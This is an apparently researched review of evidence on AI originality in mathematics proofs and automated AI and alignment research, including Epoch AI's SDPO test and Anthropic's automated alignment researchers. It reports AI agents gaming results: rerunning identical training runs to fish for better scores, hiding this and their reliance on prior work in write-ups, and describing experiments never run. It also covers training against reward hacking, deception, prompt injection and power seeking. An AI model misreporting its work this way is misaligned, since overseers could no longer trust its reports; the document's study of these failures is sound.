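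These towers belong to algebraic number theory, while the question is about geometry, but some connection between the two subjects was already known. The mathematician Noga Alon has remarked that problems like this one are closely connected to deep questions in number theory. Mathematicians already knew how to build such towers and had counted numbers of magnitude 1 in a fixed field. The model seems to have combined known tools from one subject to answer a question in another, much as Swanson did with fish oil.

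### How original are the methods?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Two days later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) published mathematicians' first responses. One came from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a manifold, a space that may be curved and have many dimensions, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work.

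Both papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer himself had already brought the trick they use out of ergodic theory, although the solutions look like imports from a distant field. The model's contribution was to apply the trick successfully to two more problems. A specialist with the trick in mind might have found one of these uses, but would have needed to know both problems well to find both.

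Opinions differ more about the most celebrated paper in the release, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Tim Santens, another respondent, had thought a result like this was "complete science fiction". But in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) sum up its originality as "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The zeta function paper does prove a new sieve (a tool for counting primes), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

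Both reactions can be right, because Santens was surprised that anyone could prove the result, while the low mark for originality is about how the model proved it. An expert's surprise is therefore poor evidence that a proof combines distant ideas, since a result can seem out of reach even when the methods needed to prove it are familiar.

### The Riemann hypothesis

About six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He describes it as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians had proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in that setting long ago. Stepanov's argument depends on counting repeated zeros, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof gets a similar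 effect from a long chain of theta lifts, operations from the theory of automorphic forms, another part of number theory.

Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler problem, and guided Claude to the right setting for doing so. Claude then got ahead of him by suggesting a chain of about √X theta lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected the chain's length to amaze other mathematicians. He says that most of the proof is a new use of methods within number theory, and that the chain comes closest to a new concept. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016.

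It is too early to be confident about any such classification. The original proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four separate machine checks had finished without errors by the next day. He also wrote a guide for human readers with the help of AI, but its 265-page second version still reduces the proof's main inequality to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians thus knew the hypothesis was true before they could say which ideas made the proof work.

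### Thirty-two of the 100 most-discussed problems

These cases are famous, and the ideas behind them may not be typical. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a wider view. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

The figures don't support the sceptical explanation that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which might require less insight than a general proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. A counterexample can also take a great deal of insight, as the one to Erdős's conjecture did.

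Both counts show that models can solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, even if the models tend toward conventional ideas. They don't show how many of the solutions were unusual combinations. To find out, someone would have to read each proof and trace where its ideas came from, or at least score its references, and most of the proofs are only weeks old.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

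In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, 25 Fields medallists objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They agreed that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could cut this process short, and that hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier ones.

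Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objection "will not age well". He argued that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians now accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages and is more than any one person can fully absorb. He doesn't think a machine's proof is necessarily at fault if many people are needed to interpret it, as may happen.

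The 3SUM proof gives some support to both sides. Claude's version used unnecessary algebra, omitted citations and was hard for non-experts to read, the faults the medallists complain about. Two people then made it usable for other researchers, much as Nguyen expects, but they managed this partly because one of them had spent years on the same approach. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 solutions could do all sorts of new things with them. A correct proof that nobody has understood is only part of a breakthrough, if a breakthrough is a synthesis that many people go on to use.

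### A hypothesis about bacteria

Biologists have to check ideas in the laboratory, which takes longer. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how some pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria. Their experiments had shown that this DNA builds its own shells but takes tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which species it can enter. In 2025 the team reported that, before these results were published, Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini models, had ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses after two days.

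The link was largely implicit in the literature. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper showing that these elements take only tails from viruses. The remaining step was to propose that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. This inference is useful, and the experiments confirm it, but it combines findings from a single specialty.

### How repeated attempts make up for a low success rate

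A model that favours conventional ideas can still find an unusual one if it tries often enough. Suppose each attempt produces a useful unusual idea with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a reliable check recognises the idea when it appears. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

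If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.0001, a single attempt almost always fails. But 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance. In general, when p is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

A skew toward conventional ideas lowers p, so success takes more attempts. For the idea that needs three unlikely choices in a row, a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 attempts at temperature 1 and about 1.65 million at temperature 0.5. The model can still produce the idea at the lower temperature, but if nucleus sampling removes the necessary choices, it cannot produce the idea however many attempts it makes.

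Repeated attempts also become too expensive well before p reaches zero. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result in OpenAI's release cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At $100 per attempt, 30,000 attempts cost $3 million, which a large company could easily afford for a famous problem. If p were one in a trillion, the same chance of success would cost $300 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

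For some open problems, p is evidently much higher than that. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. More attempts might produce results on some of the other 91%, but others may need an idea the model will practically never produce.

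An average can hide this difference. Suppose p is 0.0002 for half of a set of problems and zero for the rest, so that it averages 0.0001. After 30,000 attempts at each problem, the model will have solved almost all of the first half and none of the second, for an overall success rate of about 50%. If p were 0.0001 for every problem, the rate would be about 95%. More attempts would hardly raise the 50%, so a company that kept increasing its computing budget would see rapid progress and then a plateau. The remaining problems would be those that need ideas outside the model's range.

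The calculation also assumes that checking an idea takes almost no effort, which is true of a proof once it is written in Lean. The 1989 trial of fish oil needed 32 patients, so similar trials of 30,000 hypotheses would need 960,000. This is Weitzman's bottleneck, and because of it an unusual idea in medicine has to look promising before anyone will test it. Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Much of alignment research has no reliable check, so this prediction does not cover it.

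When results take a lot of work to check, raising the chance that each attempt succeeds makes more sense than making more attempts. Akmal's notes probably did this for the 3SUM problem. They were an unfinished record of an approach that had failed on every identity he tried. Given these notes, two public models succeeded on the first attempt. Researchers rarely publish such notes, so training data drawn from published work will contain few of them.

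## Agents asked to do open-ended research

In most research, people don't know in advance what the result should be, as they do when proving a known conjecture. They also have to choose an approach, work out whether a bad result comes from a flawed idea or faulty code, and decide what is worth reporting. Several groups tested AI agents on such work in 2026 and found that the agents could do much of the engineering but relied on known ideas and often misjudged their own results. When the research group Epoch AI asked two of the agents to match a recent human invention, the better one achieved 15% of the invention's benefit.

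### The invention they had to match

Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). It improves on a common kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. The usual method, GRPO, gives every token in an attempt the same credit:

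credit = reward for the attempt − average reward for the group

Suppose two of eight attempts at a coding problem pass, so the average reward is 0.25. Every token in a passing attempt gets a credit of 0.75, which makes it more likely in future. Every token in a failing attempt gets −0.25, even those in correct lines. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

But a failed program often produces an error message, such as a division by zero on line 73. SDPO shows the same model this message, or a correct solution from another attempt, and recalculates how probable each token of the original answer now is:

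credit = log (probability with the feedback / probability without it)

If the faulty token's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.06, its credit is log 0.1, or about −2.3. A token whose probability doesn't change gets zero. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens the model would have written differently if it had been shown what went wrong. On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

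Most of the ideas combined in SDPO already existed. Researchers had long used distillation to make a weaker model imitate a stronger one, and had applied it to the weaker model's own answers. In 2022 Charlie Snell and colleagues trained a model to imitate how it behaved when given extra context. Researchers also commonly showed models their errors so the models could correct them. The idea for SDPO came from a discussion in which one of the researchers, Lejs Behric, pointed out that distillation from a strong teacher gives credit token by token. The team's contribution was to get the same benefit without a stronger teacher.

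SDPO thus combines existing methods from a single field. Hübotter and colleagues also cite similar work that other groups were doing at the same time, so other researchers could probably have found the idea easily, unlike the "alien" ideas that Artiles and colleagues look for. An agent that fails to find SDPO has missed a combination of fairly closely related methods.

### Fifteen percent and two percent

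*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI ran the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. They had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each model's score was the share of SDPO's improvement that its method achieved.

The budget of 3,000 GPU-hours was large, but not large enough for blind search. In the SDPO paper, a training run on science questions took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. At that rate, the budget would cover 125 runs. If each run tested an independent idea, at least one idea in about 40 would have to work for an agent to have a 95% chance of success. Systems that search for proofs can succeed with a far smaller fraction of working ideas.

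On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15%. That would be an improvement of about one point if SDPO's lead in Epoch AI's test was close to the 7.6 points in the original paper. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 was 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

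Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. They also barely acknowledged existing work, although their reasoning showed they had drawn on it. The attempts were therefore conventional, and the write-ups hid this, much like the proposals Gupta and Pruthi examined.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this makes a useless method look good. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. That may be more than Sol's real gain. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing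 in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

### When the agents knew the answer

Before Epoch AI published its results, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models could no longer be used to test whether agents would invent the idea themselves, but they could be used to test whether lacking the idea was the only obstacle. If it was, agents with the idea in their training data should have matched the human result.

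| Agent | Source of its knowledge of SDPO | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Reused earlier methods | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Proposed a mechanism that did little | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training data | Rebuilt part of SDPO | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Training data | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it | Below SDPO |
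| Claude Fable 5 | The paper's text | Worked from the paper | Below SDPO |

Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention it in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO after several experiments went badly, then presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score.

These results show that the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them. Fable 5.1 discarded an idea that works, probably because it mistook a fault in its own version for a fault in the method. An agent that invented SDPO unaided could have made the same mistake and ended up with the same score as an agent that never had the idea. The 85% of the gain that Sol missed therefore does not measure how much imagination it lacked. Telling these failures apart requires reading the record of what each agent considered and why it stopped.

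The human team also had advantages that the comparison doesn't capture. Hübotter began the project in the summer of 2025 and worked on it full time until the paper appeared the following January. Ten co-authors contributed ideas, code or advice, and good judgement about a disappointing experiment may come partly from having colleagues to ask.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues avoided leaked answers by using unpublished papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

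The team's own account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents gave up their ambitious goals within a day, didn't change their approach later and ignored some of their instructions. They were held back by settling early for an easier question and staying with it for the remaining days, not by trouble writing or running code.

Fable 5.1 and these agents both had trouble using their results to decide what to do next. Fable 5.1 abandoned a good method too soon, while the agents kept to a poor plan for too long. More computing alone won't fix this, because an agent can use all of it on the wrong plan.

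The original authors were well qualified to grade the work because few people know the question better. But they had already chosen their own approach and may have undervalued a different one, much as the scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Also, with only two projects, an agent that usually succeeds could still fail at both.

### Reused ideas and first attempts

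Epoch AI found similar habits when it tried to have models do its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Staff judge the results by the standard they expect of one another. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

In the next round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

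A language model that relies on its first attempt misses the extra variety that Zhang and colleagues got by asking for a different answer each time. If it also prefers its own work to better alternatives, generating ten ideas may not help much, because it still has to choose among them.

However, the scores are rising fast. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of it in a later round. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to about 82% in less than a month. A failure by a model from the summer is therefore weak evidence about what next year's models will do.

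### 936 agents and their journal

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) describes the largest experiment, in which 936 agents built a research community. They worked for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories and wrote 936 studies. People ran the laboratories and set the topics and budgets, but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts.

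How far agents trail humans in novelty depends heavily on the comparison. In one of two comparisons in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and a matched set of human preprints from the same months, without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agent studies scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance, but 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour.

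The 0.39-point gap is small, and the measure is doubtful. The Gemini judges read only the text of the papers. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 text-only AI judges tested failed a basic check involving text with its words scrambled. Earlier tests also found that AI judges tend to give middling scores for novelty, which would shrink any real difference.

The second comparison, of what the papers contributed, set the agents' 125 main studies of continual learning (how a model can learn new things without losing old ones) against 166 papers on the subject from major conferences.

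| Contribution | Human conference papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

The gap here is very large, but this comparison puts the agents at a greater disadvantage because conferences select papers partly for novelty, while the agents' studies had passed no such filter. A set of ordinary human preprints on continual learning would probably fall between the two columns. Still, Ahmad and colleagues found that when agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Selection can't easily explain that difference.

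In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. This complicates the earlier evidence that models seldom look for faults or propose null hypotheses. In this community, negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and the agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies. Models' reluctance to report null results may depend partly on what earns credit. However, in 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, the agents wrongly treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

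The community also did little to widen the search. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and agents built on the same models shared blind spots. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. So hundreds of agents can explore fewer ideas than their number suggests, unless someone designs the system to keep their searches separate.

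### Where the agents do better

The results in *ScientistTwo* (2026) look much more favourable. Two automated reviewers scored its system's papers higher than the average accepted paper at two leading machine-learning conferences. But the system started from papers that those conferences had accepted, 33 from one and four from the other, so people had already found a promising subject and shown that it could lead to a publishable result.

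Agents that choose their own questions do less well. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent started with a broad research area and produced five finished papers without further human input on the research. AI reviewers considered the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. The one- or two-sentence description of the research area also affected what kind of research the agent did, so the instructions may explain some of the low novelty.

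Agents seem to do best with a clear target. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) takes the code behind a computer science paper, deletes the paper's contribution and asks an agent to write something that performs as well. A judge program scores the agent's changes while the agent works. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of 48 tasks, but no agent passed any of 16 others. The test measures performance, not originality, so an agent can pass by inventing a method, adapting an old one or remembering the deleted one.

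Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) describes a test of nine agents on "Into the Unknown", a set of open questions from US national laboratories. None met the experts' full requirements, 114 of their 135 submissions failed an integrity check, and several agents described experiments they had never run. These results provide little evidence about the agents' ideas, because a submission with a good hypothesis still fails if its experiment was invented.

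### Keeping the answer out of the training data

A fair test of invention needs a discovery that isn't in the model's training data, so each discovery is usable only for a short time. Epoch AI's task was sound for Sol and Fable 5, but the answer was probably in the next models' training data before the write-up was finished. The strongest models are usually the newest, so they are the most likely to have been trained on any published result. Older discoveries make even worse tests, because the training data will include the original paper and years of explanations.

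Tasks stay useful as tests for longer if they are kept secret. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers, and *FrontierCS 2* keeps more than 100 further tasks private. But unpublished discoveries are scarce, and researchers who have them must trust the testers not to reveal them, which is one reason the samples are so small. A private benchmark can also leak once it is run on models through a company's servers.

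Even if a paper is kept secret, a model may have learned its idea elsewhere. Other groups were working on methods like SDPO at the same time, and a model could learn the essential step from one of their papers without seeing the name. Excluding all related work would be wrong, since the human inventors had read earlier work too, but the model should have to make the final connection itself. Astra's search for "SDPO" showed that it already knew of the method, but a model that had learned the idea under another name would leave no such clue and would appear to have invented it.

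## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Some alignment problems can be scored automatically, so an agent can learn within hours whether an idea works. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which teams of Claude agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers, worked on such problems. In April the agents far outscored two people on a problem about supervising stronger models, and in August they outscored the ideas of 28 alignment researchers on several kinds of bad behaviour. The agents' methods were mostly mixtures or refinements of published techniques, and without guidance a team soon settled on a few of them. Spreading the agents across different ideas seemed to raise the score a lot in April but made no measurable difference in August.

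### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, or training a capable model on labels from a less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future problem. Developers train today's assistants partly on people's judgments of their answers, but people won't be able to judge the work of a model much smarter than they are. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise such a model, so the researchers used a small model in place of the person.

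A student trained this way might copy its teacher's mistakes. But a strong model has already learned a lot from text, and it may need the labels only to tell which knowledge to apply. Suppose a teacher marks computer programs as correct or incorrect and gets the difficult ones wrong. The student may still infer that the labels are about whether the programs run properly, and then judge the difficult ones better than its teacher.

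Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far this succeeds:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student gets when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap between a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and a student from the GPT-4 family. They recovered nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, but none of their methods worked in every setting.

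They acknowledge that the analogy has weaknesses. A small model's errors may differ from a person's. The student was also trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, whereas a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The student had to decide which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, posted its findings to a shared forum and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

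The comparison between the people and the agents was uneven. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have had 112. The people were tuning known methods, not trying to invent new ones, so their score of 0.23 measures how well those methods worked rather than how inventive the people were. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so their score of 0.97 is the best of many results on the same test data. Some of that score is probably luck, but the gap of 0.74 is too large for luck to be the main explanation.

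### Entropy collapse

To track the variety of the agents' ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families:

- self-training
- ensembles
- distillation
- data filtering
- confidence weighting
- changes to the loss function
- unsupervised elicitation
- curricula
- methods that use the model's internal activity
- evolutionary methods
- other

They then calculated the entropy of the families the agents were working on at each moment. The entropy is about 3.2 bits if nine agents work on nine different families, and about 1 bit if they split almost evenly between two.

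When the agents chose their own directions, the entropy fell quickly. The whole team concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies what seems to be the same problem in agents that write research proposals together.

The remedy was to give each agent a different, vague direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) mentions suggesting interpretability tools to one agent and reweighting the training data to another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third example, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". With these directions, the entropy stayed high and the team improved faster. It reached a final score of 0.97, while the team without directions reached almost three times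 the human score, which is a little under 0.7.

Wen and colleagues report only one team of nine agents for each setting, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. People also wrote the directions, and Clark points out that the agents' success therefore depended partly on people to supply variety. He adds that models that could set good directions themselves would take over the main role left to people in this experiment.

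Vagueness appears to matter as much as variety. In smaller trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with them. The pool was heavily skewed toward self-training, and more rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that committed to one wasted time on it instead of following up early results. A fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, write code, test) also hurt performance, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had run a small test of the assumption behind an idea.

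### What an "alien" method is made of

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive but call a few "alien", which seems to mean that people would not have considered them. Their example is Overlap Density, a method that reached a PGR of 0.75.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already used the name "overlap density" in a theory of why a student model can outperform its teacher. Overlap density is the share of training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. For example, a chatbot answer might be both rude and factually wrong. A weak teacher marks it down for rudeness, and the student, which can also detect the error, can learn that errors are bad. Later it can mark down an answer that is polite but wrong. Shin and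 colleagues also published a procedure for finding examples that contain both patterns.

The agents' method has a similar aim but chooses examples differently. It uses the untrained student to convert each example into a vector, then scores the example on four signals.

| Signal | Standard technique behind it | Examples it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Logistic regression, tested on examples left out of its training | Those whose teacher label follows from the student's own representation |
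| Agreement | Nearest neighbours | Those whose neighbours have the same teacher label |
| Density | Average distance to nearest neighbours | Those in well-populated regions |
| Moderate uncertainty | Entropy of the teacher's prediction | Those where the teacher is about 89% sure |

The method standardises the four scores, adds them up with different weights and trains the student on the top half of the examples. The last signal is the least obvious, since most people would keep the examples on which the teacher was surest. The agents explain in their code that a very confident teacher may be relying on a shortcut.

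This method isn't alien in the sense of Artiles and colleagues, because every part of it is familiar in machine learning and three researchers had applied its central concept to the same problem 16 months earlier. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.62, makes resourceful use of an existing concept, epiplexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) had defined only three months earlier, in January. It estimates how much a model can learn from an example by how far the training loss on that example falls.

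A method with a PGR of 0.93 looks more like an unusual combination. It starts with contrast-consistent search, a technique from earlier work led by Burns. This looks inside a model for a direction in its activity that gives opposite answers to opposite claims, such as "A is better" and "B is better", and it needs no labels. The agents used the result to decide how far to trust each of the teacher's labels. After some ordinary training, they improved the student with evolution strategies, which nudge a model's parameters at random and move them toward the nudges that score best. This score needs no labels either:

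score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives that the first of two answers is better, and q is the probability it gives that the new first answer is better after the two are swapped. A student that prefers the same answer both times, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, scores 0.8. One that favours whichever answer comes first, with p = q = 0.9, scores 0.16, and an undecided one scores 0. A student that consistently prefers the worse answer also scores 0.8, so the method still needs the teacher's labels to steer the student towards the better answer.

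Both techniques already existed, and using the consistency of a model's answers as the target for an evolutionary search is a clever way to combine them. But like the solution to the 3SUM problem, the method draws on only one field.

### Mathematics, code and a production model

A method that the agents found by repeated scoring might work only on the data used for scoring. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the two leading methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

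Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* therefore goes too far in concluding that the results "vanished in production". The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, then combines the teacher's label with the student's own prediction. The production model's predictions were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers asked for them only as a single letter, A or B.

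One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence about the others. The failure is consistent with the researchers' view that the agents tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. The score of an idea that depends on such features overstates its value as a discovery.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gave agents the more practical job of training small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, wrote a short paper on each, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the score to a shared leaderboard. Across the ten behaviours, they proposed 1,601 methods.

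The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. If the untrained model scores 0.4 on a test and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half of the distance to a perfect 1. Each failure has three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower when the results are uneven. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 35% but a geometric mean of 22%. If a method closes none of the gap on even one test, its overall score is zero.

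| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best agent method | Human ideas collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 7 |
| Social bias | Lets demographic groups affect its answers | 60% | 4 |
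| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% | 0 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 0 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up in Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts and never selected a cheating attempt as the winner.

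The claim that the methods preserve general ability leaves room for sizable drops. Instruction-following ability fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check would usually detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents had more success with a production model than they had in April. Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only the failures the agent was working on, and Anthropic's full training has to address many others as well.

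### One technique per problem

For each failure, the agents converged on one training technique, usually the most common one in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

Convergence can be reasonable, since good researchers also stick with what works. The researchers tested this on sycophancy by restricting the techniques the agents could use. Agents limited to imitating example answers closed at most 6% of the gap. Adding self-distillation, in which the model learns to match a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The agents had settled on a technique much better than the obvious alternative, but nobody knows how it compares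 with techniques they never tried.

Methods with the same label also varied. About three-quarters of the unrestricted sycophancy methods added activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The winning method steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate it, but sorting by main technique groups it with the other methods. The 98% therefore shows that the agents shared a starting point, but not that they had the same idea hundreds of times. The idea atoms of Artiles and colleagues were similarly coarse.

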